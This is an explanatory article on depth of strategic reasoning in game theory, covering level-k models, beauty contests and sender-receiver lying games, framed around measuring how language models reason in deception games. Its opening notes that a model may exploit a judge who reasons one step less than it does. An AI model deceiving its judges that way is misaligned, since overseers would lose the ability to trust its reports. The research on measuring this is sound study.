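# Depth of Strategic Reasoning in Language Models Playing Deception Games

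## Levels of strategic reasoning and how they are estimated from play

Depth of strategic reasoning measures how many times a player asks "what will the others do, and what is my best reply?" before choosing an action. Experimental economists developed the measure in the 1990s because people in laboratory games departed from the predictions of game theory in systematic ways. A player of depth 0 ignores the others. A player of depth 1 makes the most profitable reply to players of depth 0, a player of depth 2 does the same against players of depth 1, and so on.

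Researchers now apply the same measure to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents. Some of the games involve deception, in which one player knows something the other does not and may lie about it. The interest is partly practical, because people and AI systems already judge reports that language models write, and a model may be able to exploit a judge who reasons one step less than it does. How much this matters depends on whether a model takes a fixed number of steps, adjusts the number to its opponent, or only seems to have a depth because of the test's design. The measure is older than language models and is easiest to follow in a guessing game.

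### The beauty contest

In the game economists call the beauty contest, each player names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

Suppose one player has no theory about what the others will do and picks a number at random. Such guesses average 50. A player who expects everybody to guess like that will guess two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A player who expects everybody to guess 33.3 will guess 22.2. The next steps are 14.8 and 9.9, and the guesses keep shrinking towards 0 without reaching it.

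Each guess after the first is a best response, meaning the action with the highest payoff given what the player believes the others will do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player best-responds to the others, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The beauty contest has exactly one equilibrium, in which everybody guesses 0. If everybody guessed 20, the target would be 13.3, and any single player could win the whole prize by guessing lower. The same is true of every other positive number. A player who guesses 22.2 has therefore reasoned correctly from a forecast of the others' guesses, which may or may not be accurate.

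The level-k model turns this into a rule. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and each level-k player best-responds to players exactly one level lower. If p is the fraction in the rules (here two thirds), the prediction is

guess at level k = 50 × p^k

With p = 1/2 the steps are 25, 12.5 and 6.25. With p = 4/3 they climb instead, to 66.7 and 88.9, until they hit the ceiling of 100. (Strictly, a player's own guess also moves the average a little. In a group of fifteen the exact level-1 reply is 32.6, a difference that researchers usually ignore.)

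The 50 in the formula is the level-0 anchor, the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason about others, and all higher levels are defined from it. Any game analysed with such levels, including a deception game, needs an anchor, which the researcher assumes rather than infers from the data.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

In level-k models, a player at level k believes that everyone else is at level k − 1, so a level-3 player believes that all the others are at level 2. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a step-k player believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, from 0 to k − 1, and correctly judges the relative proportions of those steps. The player's only mistake is to ignore anyone at step k or above.

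The model then needs a distribution of steps in the population. Camerer and colleagues reasoned that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so the share of players who take step k, relative to the share who stop at k − 1, should fall as k rises. If it falls in proportion to 1/k, the result is a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model has a single parameter, τ (tau), which is the average number of steps of reasoning players take. When Camerer and colleagues instead let the share of players at each step up to the seventh vary freely, the fit improved by less than 1 percent in four of five data sets.

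If τ = 1.5, about 22 percent of players take no steps of reasoning, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two, and the remaining fifth take three or more. A step-2 player assumes that everyone else is in the first two groups, which rescale to 40 percent at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. The level-k model predicts a guess of 22.2 for the same player, because it assumes the player expects everyone else to be at step 1.

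The two models' predictions diverge at higher levels. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, the step-3 guess is 23.9 and the step-4 guess is 22.8, after which the guesses settle at about 22.3. A very deep thinker in this model has a nearly accurate view of the population, whose average guess is about 33.5, and guesses two thirds of that average. In the level-k model, such a player guesses close to 0 and loses against ordinary people. Because guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model barely change at higher steps, they can hardly distinguish a player who takes five steps in this game from one who takes ten.

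The two models are still closely related. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) adds one parameter for how heavily a player overweights opponents just below the player's own depth. The resulting formula gives the cognitive hierarchy guess when there is no overweighting and approaches the level-k guess as the overweighting becomes total.

### Fitting levels to choices

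Real guesses scatter. Somebody who writes 35 may be a level-1 player who rounded, or a level-0 player who happened to land there. The usual solution is to treat every choice as some level's prediction plus random error, and then to look for the mixture of levels that makes the observed choices most probable. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. For a mixture of levels the quantity to maximise is

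L = product over all players i of [ π₀ f₀(xᵢ) + π₁ f₁(xᵢ) + π₂ f₂(xᵢ) + … ]

where xᵢ is the guess of player i, πₖ is the share of level-k players, and fₖ(xᵢ) is the probability density of that guess for a level-k player.

Suppose level-0 guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100, while level-1 and level-2 guesses are normally distributed around 33.3 and 22.2 with a standard deviation of 5. A guess of 24 has a density of 0.010 under level 0, 0.014 under level 1 and 0.075 under level 2. If the three levels start with equal shares, the guess has a 76 percent probability of coming from a level-2 player, 14 percent from a level-1 player and 10 percent from a level-0 player. The algorithm calculates these probabilities for every player, averages them to get new shares, re-estimates the centre and spread of each cluster where the researcher has not fixed them, and repeats these steps until the estimates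 stop changing.

Level-0 players also keep every predicted probability above zero, because they randomise over all the options. The likelihood is a product, so one choice with a predicted probability of zero would make it zero, however well the model fitted everyone else. The search is simpler for the cognitive hierarchy model because τ alone determines all the shares.

Kader and Lee (2025) applied the procedure to AI in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They gave each of six language models the beauty contest 100 times, in separate prompts, and estimated the shares of levels 0 to 4 and of the equilibrium, along with τ. The calculation is the same as for people, but a share such as "30 percent level 2" describes how one model's answers vary from run to run, whereas in a sample of 100 students it describes a mixed population.

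### What people do

The human benchmark starts with *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), in which 67 students played the two-thirds game in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13 a round. First-round guesses averaged 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and only 6 percent guessed below 10. Nearly half the guesses fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, the ranges around the level-1 and level-2 predictions, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who reasoned two steps would have beaten one who chose the equilibrium of 0.

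Nagel also varied the fraction, which tests the ladder better than any one average. With p = 1/2 the mean fell to 27.05, and the guesses again gathered around the first two steps. With p = 4/3 the mean rose to 60.12, and the guesses still clustered around the steps that start from 50. The textbook account of how people reason does not explain this clustering. In that account, a player starts from 100 and rules out numbers that cannot win, which with p = 2/3 means first those above 66.7, then those above 44.4, and so on. With p = 4/3 there is nothing to rule out.

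Every group played four rounds and heard the result after each. In one of the two-thirds groups, the average fell from 39.7 to 28.6, then 20.2, then 16.7. Nagel measured each round's steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, and the most common depth stayed at two throughout. By this measure, the averages fell because players started from a lower number each round, not because they learned to think more deeply. First-round choices are therefore cleaner evidence of depth than later ones, in people and presumably in language models that receive feedback.

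The figure has held up for three decades. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the two-thirds game with 72 students at the University of Virginia. The mean was 36.56, and they could not statistically distinguish the distribution from Nagel's. They were trying to replicate a 2014 experiment whose subjects had averaged 43.93. The seven-point gap probably reflects differences between the subjects, and it is a fair indication of how much the means of two ordinary samples can differ.

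Unusual samples lie much further apart. In 1997 three publications invited their readers to play: the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Readers had one to two weeks to reply and could win prizes worth hundreds of dollars or a pair of business-class flights across the Atlantic. About 7,900 entries came in, with averages of 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared the entries with those of students and economists, and estimated these shares of levels, in percent:

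| Sample | Guesses | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 86 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Classroom | 138 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Take-home | 119 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
| Economists and game-theory students | 146 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |

Nagel and colleagues estimated the cluster centres for levels 1 to 3 from the data. When they fitted one set of clusters to all the samples together, the centres were 33.45, 22.56 and 13.48, compared with predictions of 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81. This is good evidence that the steps are in the data and are not an artefact of the method. However, the share of players at each level varies drastically between groups. More than half of those trained in game theory play the equilibrium, compared with none of the laboratory participants.

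Time to think seems to help. Students who took the problem home for a week were four times as likely to land at level 3 as similar students who answered in class, though they reached the equilibrium less often. Level 3 was the better choice, at least among the newspaper readers, where the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 beauty-contest samples by matching the average guess in each, and found a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61 (their introduction prints 1.61 as the median). For 60 games of other kinds, they used maximum likelihood and got a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They therefore suggest 1.5 as a reasonable default for a new game. But estimates vary widely between groups: 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for people in their eighties, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio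 managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one variant of the beauty contest, the estimate roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4 a round. In unpublished data on signalling games, where one player has private information and the other must infer it from the first player's actions, the estimate was below 1.

### What a fitted level leaves open

The most important gap is between what players can work out and what they expect of others. Many of the German magazine's readers explained their entries, and Nagel and colleagues picked out 50 who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium. Of these, 29 then entered a higher number. They could reason through unlimited steps but judged that the other readers could not or would not. Estimating levels from the numbers alone puts some of these 29 at level 2 or 3. The other 21 entered a number between 0 and 1 and so count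 as the deepest reasoners in the sample, although they had misjudged the other readers and could not win.

Players can also appear to reason more deeply than they did. Another 21 readers reported that they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or a school class. Half of them entered a number between 12 and 17, where the winning numbers lay, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. Their entries look like those of level-3 players, but they may have only measured an average and multiplied it by two thirds.

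To separate capacity from belief, the experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed, for instance by telling the same player that the opponent is a novice and later that the opponent is an expert. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite work by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta that formally separates a player's own depth from the player's belief about the opponent's depth and lets each respond to the stakes. Without such variation, an estimated level doesn't set an upper limit on the player's capacity. It measures only how many steps the player found worth using against these opponents on this occasion.

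A second weakness is the anchor. Wang and colleagues got at it by putting their subjects into teams of two. Before deciding, each player sent the partner a suggested number and a message arguing for it, and research assistants combed the messages for beliefs about people who do not think strategically. Thirty-five of the 72 players stated such a belief. The beliefs averaged 57.6, and only 13 of them were exactly 50. Now consider a player who thinks that naive people guess 75, which is well within the range that Wang and colleagues found. One step from there leads to 50 and two steps lead to 33.3. This player has taken two steps and a standard fit records one. (The actual naive players averaged 49.8, so the usual anchor describes their behaviour well. What it misses is other people's opinion of them.)

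The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of errors. Nagel and colleagues used bell curves. *A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions* (2010) reanalyzed the same guesses with a more flexible family of curves and without a separate level 3. The estimated share of players at the equilibrium rose from 55 to 62 percent among the theorists and from 0 to 4 percent in the laboratory. Differences of a few points between two estimated shares should therefore carry little weight, whether the players are students or language models.

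Averages like τ can mislead more badly. The game theorists were split between people who chose the equilibrium and people who expected others not to, so their τ of 3.7 does not mean that they typically took three or four steps. The cognitive hierarchy model with that value predicts a most common guess of 16, but theirs was 0, because no single Poisson distribution has the shape of this split.

Finally, a game's rules can make it impossible to estimate depth of reasoning from play. With only two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. A language model's answer of 0 in a two-player beauty contest therefore reflects this feature of the rules and is not evidence of how many steps it would take in a group of eleven. Researchers also disagree about whether a person keeps the same level from one game to the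 next.

### The 11-20 game and the inspection game

In the 11-20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets a bonus of $20. The natural level-0 choice is 20 because it guarantees the most money. Level 1 undercuts it with 19, level 2 asks for 18, and level 3 asks for 17. The game is popular for measuring depth of reasoning because each request corresponds directly to a level.

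Unlike the beauty contest, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because for any pair of requests at least one player would gain by switching. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11, the lowest request, is 20, so the cycle repeats. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that give every request in use the same average payoff and no other request a higher one. Asking for 20 brings 20 for certain. Asking for 19 brings an average of 19 plus 20 times the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so the two are equally good when that chance is 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16. The remaining 25 percent goes to 15, and lower requests earn less on average. Because the best responses form a cycle, a request of 20 could come from level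 0 or level 10, but researchers assume level 0.

That assumption can fail. In a version known as Extreme, the numbers are arranged in a row of boxes in the order 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end, and the bonus goes to whoever picks the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. A level 1 player should now pick 11, and a level 9 player should pick 19. People still tend to choose 19 and 20, so inferring levels from choices alone would place many of them at level 9. Wang and colleagues read the messages that their subjects sent in this game and classified 31 of the 72 as level 0. Eight of those 31 had suggested 19 because it was a high number.

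In an inspection game, one player, such as a taxpayer, chooses whether to comply with a rule, and the other, an inspector, chooses whether to pay for a check. Suppose the taxpayer gains 10 by evading if the inspector doesn't check, loses 40 by evading if the inspector does, and gets 0 by complying. A check costs the inspector 5, and an undetected evasion costs the inspector 50.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here either. If the taxpayer always complies, the inspector has no reason to check, but without checks the taxpayer gains by evading, which makes checks worthwhile again. In the randomised equilibrium, the inspector checks 20 percent of the time, so the taxpayer's expected gain from evading equals the expected loss (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40). The taxpayer evades 10 percent of the time, so the inspector's expected gain from a check equals its cost (0.1 × 50 = 5). Each side's rate depends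 on the other side's payoffs, so raising the penalty from 40 to 90 halves the rate of checks but does not change the rate of evasion.

This game measures depth less precisely than the other two because each player has only two options. Suppose that level-0 players in both roles toss a coin. A level-1 taxpayer, who expects a check half the time, complies. So does a level-2 taxpayer, who expects a level-1 inspector to check. Levels 3 and 4 evade because they expect no check, and levels 5 and 6 comply again. A single decision to comply is therefore consistent with at least four different levels. Adding a second game with a penalty of 5 instead of 40 distinguishes the first four levels, because in that game a level-1 taxpayer evades, levels 2 and 3 comply, and level 4 evades, which gives each level a different pair of choices across the two games.

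## How the levels work in games of lying, and what people do in them

In an inspection game, the taxpayer says nothing and the inspector learns only what a check reveals, but most deception happens through messages. Economists study it with sender-receiver games, in which the sender learns a fact and sends a message about it, and the receiver reads the message and chooses an action that determines what both players earn. The message is usually cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send, it binds neither player, and the receiver cannot check it.

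### Lies and deception

In these games, a lie is a message whose plain meaning the sender knows to be false. A sender deceives by choosing a message they expect to leave the receiver with a false belief that benefits the sender.

Lying and deceiving usually go together, but either can happen without the other. If an analyst adds ten points to every forecast and the client knows to subtract them, the analyst is lying but deceives nobody. A person can also deceive by telling the truth to someone who will assume the opposite. Economists call this truthful deception, and it causes most of the difficulty in measuring how deeply a liar reasons.

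### The ladder of exaggeration

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, introduce the problem with the example of Henry Blodget, who covered internet stocks for the investment bank Merrill Lynch during the technology bubble. The bank rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and from 1999 to 2001 Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5. One company kept its favourable rating while its share price fell from $22.69 to around $4 and Blodget disparaged it in private emails to colleagues. In such a case, the analyst and the investor both prefer that investors buy good stocks and sell bad ones. But the analyst's bank wants business from the companies, so the analyst would like investors to buy somewhat more than they should.

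Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled this kind of conflict in 1982. The sender learns the state of the world, a number w. The receiver earns most by choosing an action equal to w, while the sender earns most if the action is w + b, where the bias b is how far above the truth the sender wants the action to be. Both players know b, but only the sender knows w.

Suppose that w is 40 and b is 10. A level-0 sender reports 40, and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the report, wants an action of 50, and therefore reports 50. A level-1 receiver sees this coming and subtracts 10 from whatever the sender reports. A level-2 sender expects the subtraction and reports 60, a level-2 receiver subtracts 20, and so on. In general,

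report of a level-k sender = w + k × b

action of a level-k receiver = report − k × b

These formulas leave out reports near the top of the scale, where senders run out of room to exaggerate. The numbering of receivers also differs slightly from that of players in a beauty contest. A level-1 receiver best-responds to a level-1 sender, not a level-0 sender, so each receiver has the same level as the sender whose reports they interpret correctly.

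The sender's level is the exaggeration divided by the bias, so anyone who later learns the true state can calculate it. The receiver sees only the report, so to the receiver a report of 60 could be an honest 60, a level-1 exaggeration of 50 or a level-2 exaggeration of 40.

In games of lying, the levels start from honesty, whereas in many other games researchers assume that level-0 players choose at random. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out that this assumption does not work for messages. A random message contains no information, so the best response is to ignore it, and a sender whom everybody ignores has no reason to prefer one message to another, so further levels would add nothing. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, adds a psychological argument that people who hear a message, even from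 an enemy, first work out what it literally means and only then think about the speaker's motives. Crawford describes the evidence for this as limited.

### The ladder with two messages

Now suppose there are only two possible messages and the players' interests are opposed. A prize is in the left or the right box. The sender knows which, and says "left" or "right". The receiver opens one box and keeps the prize if it is there. Otherwise the sender gets it.

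| Level | Sender | What the sender expects of the receiver | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | nothing in particular | believes |
| 1 | lies | belief | inverts |
| 2 | tells the truth | inversion | believes |
| 3 | lies | belief | inverts |

The pattern repeats every two levels. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to open whichever box it does not name, so it names the right one. An honest sender who has never thought about the receiver sends the same message. The level of a sender who tells the truth could therefore be any even number, including 0, and the level of one who lies could be any odd number. More rounds of the same game do not narrow down the level, because each level does the same thing every time. Receivers are also hard to tell apart, since a credulous receiver and a level-2 receiver both open the box that the sender names. Finding out how many steps a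 sender took, whether the sender is a student or a language model, requires evidence besides the message.

Crawford illustrates the second step with an episode from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by the easy main road or the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao has read that a commander should make a show of force where he is weak, so he concludes that the fires are a bluff and takes the Huarong Road. The fires truthfully signal where Kongming is, and he lit them because he expected Cao Cao not to believe them.

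In the table above, Cao Cao is a level-1 receiver and Kongming a level-2 sender. Crawford counts every best response as a separate level, so he puts them at levels 2 and 3. Both counts are valid, but levels from two studies of deception can be compared directly only if the studies number their receivers the same way.

### What equilibrium predicts

When the sender and receiver have opposed interests, the only stable outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages have no connection with the truth and the receiver ignores them. If a message did contain information about the prize, the receiver would use it to win more often at the sender's expense, so the sender would do better to send an uninformative one.

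When interests only partly conflict, the sender can still convey some information. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. If reports were precise, the sender would be tempted to exaggerate slightly. With only a few possible messages, even the smallest lie may mislead the receiver more than the sender wants, which gives the sender a reason to be honest.

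The arithmetic is simple in the standard example, where w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and each player's loss is the squared distance from the ideal action. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. This sender's ideal action, the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which requires that

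width of the upper interval = width of the lower interval + 4b

Since each interval is wider than the one below by 4b, only a few of them fit between 0 and 1. The maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 1/20, there can be at most three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. With b = 1/8, there can be at most two, with the boundary at 0.25. When b is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible.

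If b = 1/8 and the true state is 0.2, the sender wants an action of 0.325, but the only available actions are 0.125 and 0.625. The honest message leads to the closer one, 0.125, so the sender tells the truth.

Receivers in these equilibria are not systematically wrong, because they know what each message means on average. Crawford regards this as the theory's main failing. Equilibrium can explain why people with conflicting interests are vague, but not why so many of them exaggerate in the direction that would benefit them if the receiver believed them, or why the exaggeration works.

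### How a rational receiver can still fall for a lie

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), Crawford offered an explanation that works when enough players are naive. The prize game is simpler than Crawford's model but shows the mechanism.

 

Suppose 60 percent of senders in the prize game always tell the truth, out of habit or principle, and the other 40 percent play to win. A receiver who knows these figures but cannot tell the two kinds of sender apart should believe every message. The receiver will then find the prize at least 60 percent of the time, compared with half the time if they ignore the messages. The strategic senders can exploit this by lying, and they win every round they play. Believing is still not a mistake, because a suspicious receiver would lose more often.

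This no longer works if only 20 percent of senders are honest. If all the others lied, receivers would believe the opposite of every message, so the strategic senders have to mix lies with truth. They lie five times in eight, which makes exactly half of all messages true, and the receiver learns nothing from them. If most senders are habitual liars, the receiver should believe the opposite of each message, and a strategic sender wins by telling the truth.

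Crawford's model has the same structure, but its senders announce what they intend to do, and both roles contain a mix of level-k and sophisticated players. The sophisticated players know how common each type is and best-respond to the whole population, including each other. Crawford reports that when sophisticated players are common in both roles, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. When they are rare, sophisticated senders choose the message that fools the most common kind of level-k receiver, and sophisticated receivers may fall for it too.

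The model also addresses a puzzle about D-Day. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. An undefended Calais would have been the better prize, so why not fake an attack on Normandy and land at Calais? In the model, no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the better prize. If they did, a sophisticated receiver would take any other message as proof of a level-k sender and respond to that, which would give sophisticated senders a reason to switch to the other message and the lesser prize. (Crawford admits that the real history was much more complicated.)

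### People reveal more than they should

Cai and Wang (2006) tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Each player earned 110 points minus a penalty that grew with the distance between the action and that player's ideal action. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. They never met the same partner twice, and each took the role of sender or receiver at random in each round.

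The table compares the correlations that they observed with those in the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | State and report: predicted | Observed | Report and action: predicted | Observed | State and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
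| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest bias, where equilibrium already predicts complete honesty, senders revealed more and receivers trusted them more than equilibrium predicts. Economists call this overcommunication. Even so, at biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions tracked the truth slightly less well than in equilibrium, because many receivers corrected for the wrong amount of exaggeration.

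The level-k model accounts for this. Except near the top of the scale, every level's report rises one for one with the true state, so a receiver who knew the sender's level could recover the state exactly. Information is lost because the receiver doesn't know the level, and more is lost when the bias is larger. For the first three levels, a report of 60 means a state of 60, 58 or 56 when b = 2, but 60, 40 or 20 when b = 20.

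The raw reports at the largest bias, b = 4, show the first step clearly. When the true state was 1, senders reported 5, the level-1 exaggeration, on 35 of 115 occasions and reported the truth on only 19. A report of 5 was more likely to come from state 1 than from state 5. Another 25 of the reports from state 1 were 9s. The remaining 36 were 3s and 7s, which the simple ladder does not assign to any level, although some may have come from senders who chose to let the computer pick a number from a set.

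Receivers lost points at this bias by trusting the messages. They earned an average of 65.84 points, but could have expected 71.59 by choosing 5 every time without reading the messages. Senders earned 36.89, compared with 29.46 in equilibrium. The messages did contain useful information, but receivers used it poorly. After a report of 9, for example, the average state was 5.96 and the average action was 6.61.

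Cai and Wang could assign about 75 percent of their participants to a type on the ladder. They also tested two other explanations for overcommunication. If people defer to experts, they should trust a sender less when the sender's information is unreliable, but making that information random 10 percent of the time had no noticeable effect. If people just need practice, they should approach equilibrium over time, but 32 participants who played 31 rounds at b = 4 showed no clear trend.

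A third explanation, quantal response equilibrium, did better. It assumes that players have correct beliefs about each other but make errors, and that they make an error less often the more it would reduce their payoff. It also fitted the data fairly well. Overcommunication alone therefore does not show that people reason in levels, and following individual senders over many rounds gives better evidence.

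Other experiments have found the same general pattern. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2009), in *Equilibrium refinement vs. level-k analysis*, compared games in which the players' interests agreed with games in which they conflicted. Babbling was more common when interests conflicted, but many players still told the truth or believed what they heard. The level-k model explained this better than the standard refinements, which are extra conditions for choosing among several equilibria. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five states.

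Experience may matter more when senders compete. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private preferences reported to one receiver, and the senders exaggerated more over time. So a sender's exaggeration in a late round does not reliably show the level at which that sender started.

### Following the senders' eyes

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) ran a similar game with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. The states, reports and actions ranged from 1 to 5, and the bias was 0, 1 or 2. In the main design, groups of six played 45 rounds with changing partners. The senders behaved much like Blodget. When they had a reason to exaggerate, they gave the lowest report in only 8 percent of rounds.

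Because each sender made many choices, the researchers could fit a level to each one. They assumed that a sender follows one level's predictions exactly in some share of rounds and makes errors in the rest, with profitable errors more likely. With so short a scale, they could not ignore the top. These are the predicted reports for a bias of 1:

| Sender | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
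|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In states 4 and 5, the last three types all report 5, so only the lower states can separate them. A test of depth that mostly used high states would therefore find plenty of exaggeration but give little evidence of how many steps of reasoning produced it.

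Of the 17 senders in the main design, one fitted level 0, four level 1, three level 2 and four the equilibrium type. Another four were sophisticated, meaning that their reports were the best response to what receivers actually did, and one fitted no type. The 16 classified senders matched their type's exact prediction in 51 to 91 percent of rounds, and their classifications did not change when the researchers left out the rounds without a bias. This is fairly good evidence that a person's level can stay the same within one game, though it does not show that the person would have the same level in another game.

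In an earlier design, the same two people played together throughout. A third of those senders fitted level 0, and reports were more truthful even at the largest bias. Wang, Spezio and Camerer attribute the difference to repeated play, which gives senders a reason to protect their reputation. A method that treats every round as a separate game classifies senders as level 0 even if they tell the truth now in order to be believed later, so these senders probably did not reason less.

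Eye-tracking gives evidence of the senders' reasoning beyond their reports. A camera recorded where ten senders in the main design looked on a screen of possible payoffs. A level-1 sender should look at the payoffs for the actions w and w + b, and a level-2 sender should also look at w + 2b. For five of the six senders whose reports the researchers had fitted to level 1 or 2, the eye movements matched that level better than any other, and the sixth was almost a tie. The evidence for level 1 is weaker than it seems, because the screen did not display the bias. Senders had to work it out by comparing payoffs, and the obvious ones to compare were those for w and w + b.

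Senders also looked at the payoffs for the true state about five times as long as at those for any other state. They seem to have had trouble imagining the position of a receiver who did not know the true state. Just after they decided, their pupils were about 2 percent larger for each extra point of exaggeration. Pupils widen with both mental effort and emotion, so guilt could explain this as well as effort could. But at the largest bias, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs exaggerated by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 0.71 for the others, and guilt should have made them exaggerate less.

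The senders' eye movements were a strong clue to the true state. Receivers picked the wrong state 58.5 percent of the time at a bias of 1 and 77.9 percent at a bias of 2. A statistical model that combined the reports with the senders' gaze cut these error rates to 28.9 and 37.9 percent. But the senders had no reason to disguise where they looked, and might have done so if they had known someone would use their gaze against them.

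### Honesty that has nothing to do with depth

The level-k model explains honest reports by a lack of strategic thought, but people may also be honest because they dislike lying. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) discusses experiments that Uri Gneezy published in 2005, in which participants deceived mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie did little harm to the other player.

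Gneezy designed treatments to show that two simple theories fail to explain the main pattern. If people disliked every lie equally, they would weigh that dislike against their own gain, and the harm to the receiver would not matter. If they cared only about how the money ended up divided, it would not matter whether they got it by lying. Battigalli and colleagues argue that guilt can explain the pattern, if people feel guilty when they leave somebody with less than that person expected.

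This can make estimates of depth too low. Somebody who can reason to level 3 but will not cheat a stranger out of much money reports the truth and is classified as level 0, and somebody who exaggerates by b because 2b would feel shameful is classified as level 1. Gneezy's results suggest that such people would also lie less as the harm to the receiver grows, so their fitted level would fall even though their reasoning had not changed. Abstract instructions that never mention deception, like those Wang, Spezio and Camerer used, can reduce this error but probably do not remove it.

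### Truth told in order to deceive

Counting only false messages can also miss deception, because some senders deceive by telling the truth. Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, argues that a true message should count as deception if the sender chose it expecting the receiver not to follow it. In a cheap-talk experiment with individuals and teams, Sutter found a large amount of this sophisticated truth-telling.

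An experimenter can't classify senders by their messages alone, and also needs to know whether they expected to be believed. In the prize game, a sender who tells the truth and expects to be believed is honest, or at least isn't trying to win by deception. One who lies and expects to be believed is an ordinary liar at level 1 or 3. One who tells the truth and expects disbelief fits level 2. A sender who lies and expects disbelief would be handing the prize to the receiver, which makes sense only as a mistake or an unusual gift.

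In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini take a similar approach. Their preregistered experiment combines a sender-receiver game with questions about the players' beliefs to identify people who tell the truth intending to deceive.

Stated expectations are much better evidence than messages alone, but they do not fully establish the sender's motive. A sender may tell the truth on principle while expecting not to be believed, and Sutter's definition would count that person as a deceiver. To separate the two motives, an experimenter can credibly tell the sender that the next receiver believes everything. A sender who was honest on principle should then keep telling the truth, while a level-2 deceiver should start to lie.

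## The view that each model has a fixed depth

In Wang, Spezio and Camerer's main experiment, most senders' choices fitted a single level of reasoning for a whole session. The simplest view of language models is that they are even more consistent, because training gives each model a fixed depth that doesn't change with the opponent or with what happened in earlier rounds. A single good measurement would then show how many steps of reasoning a model takes when it lies or judges a lie.

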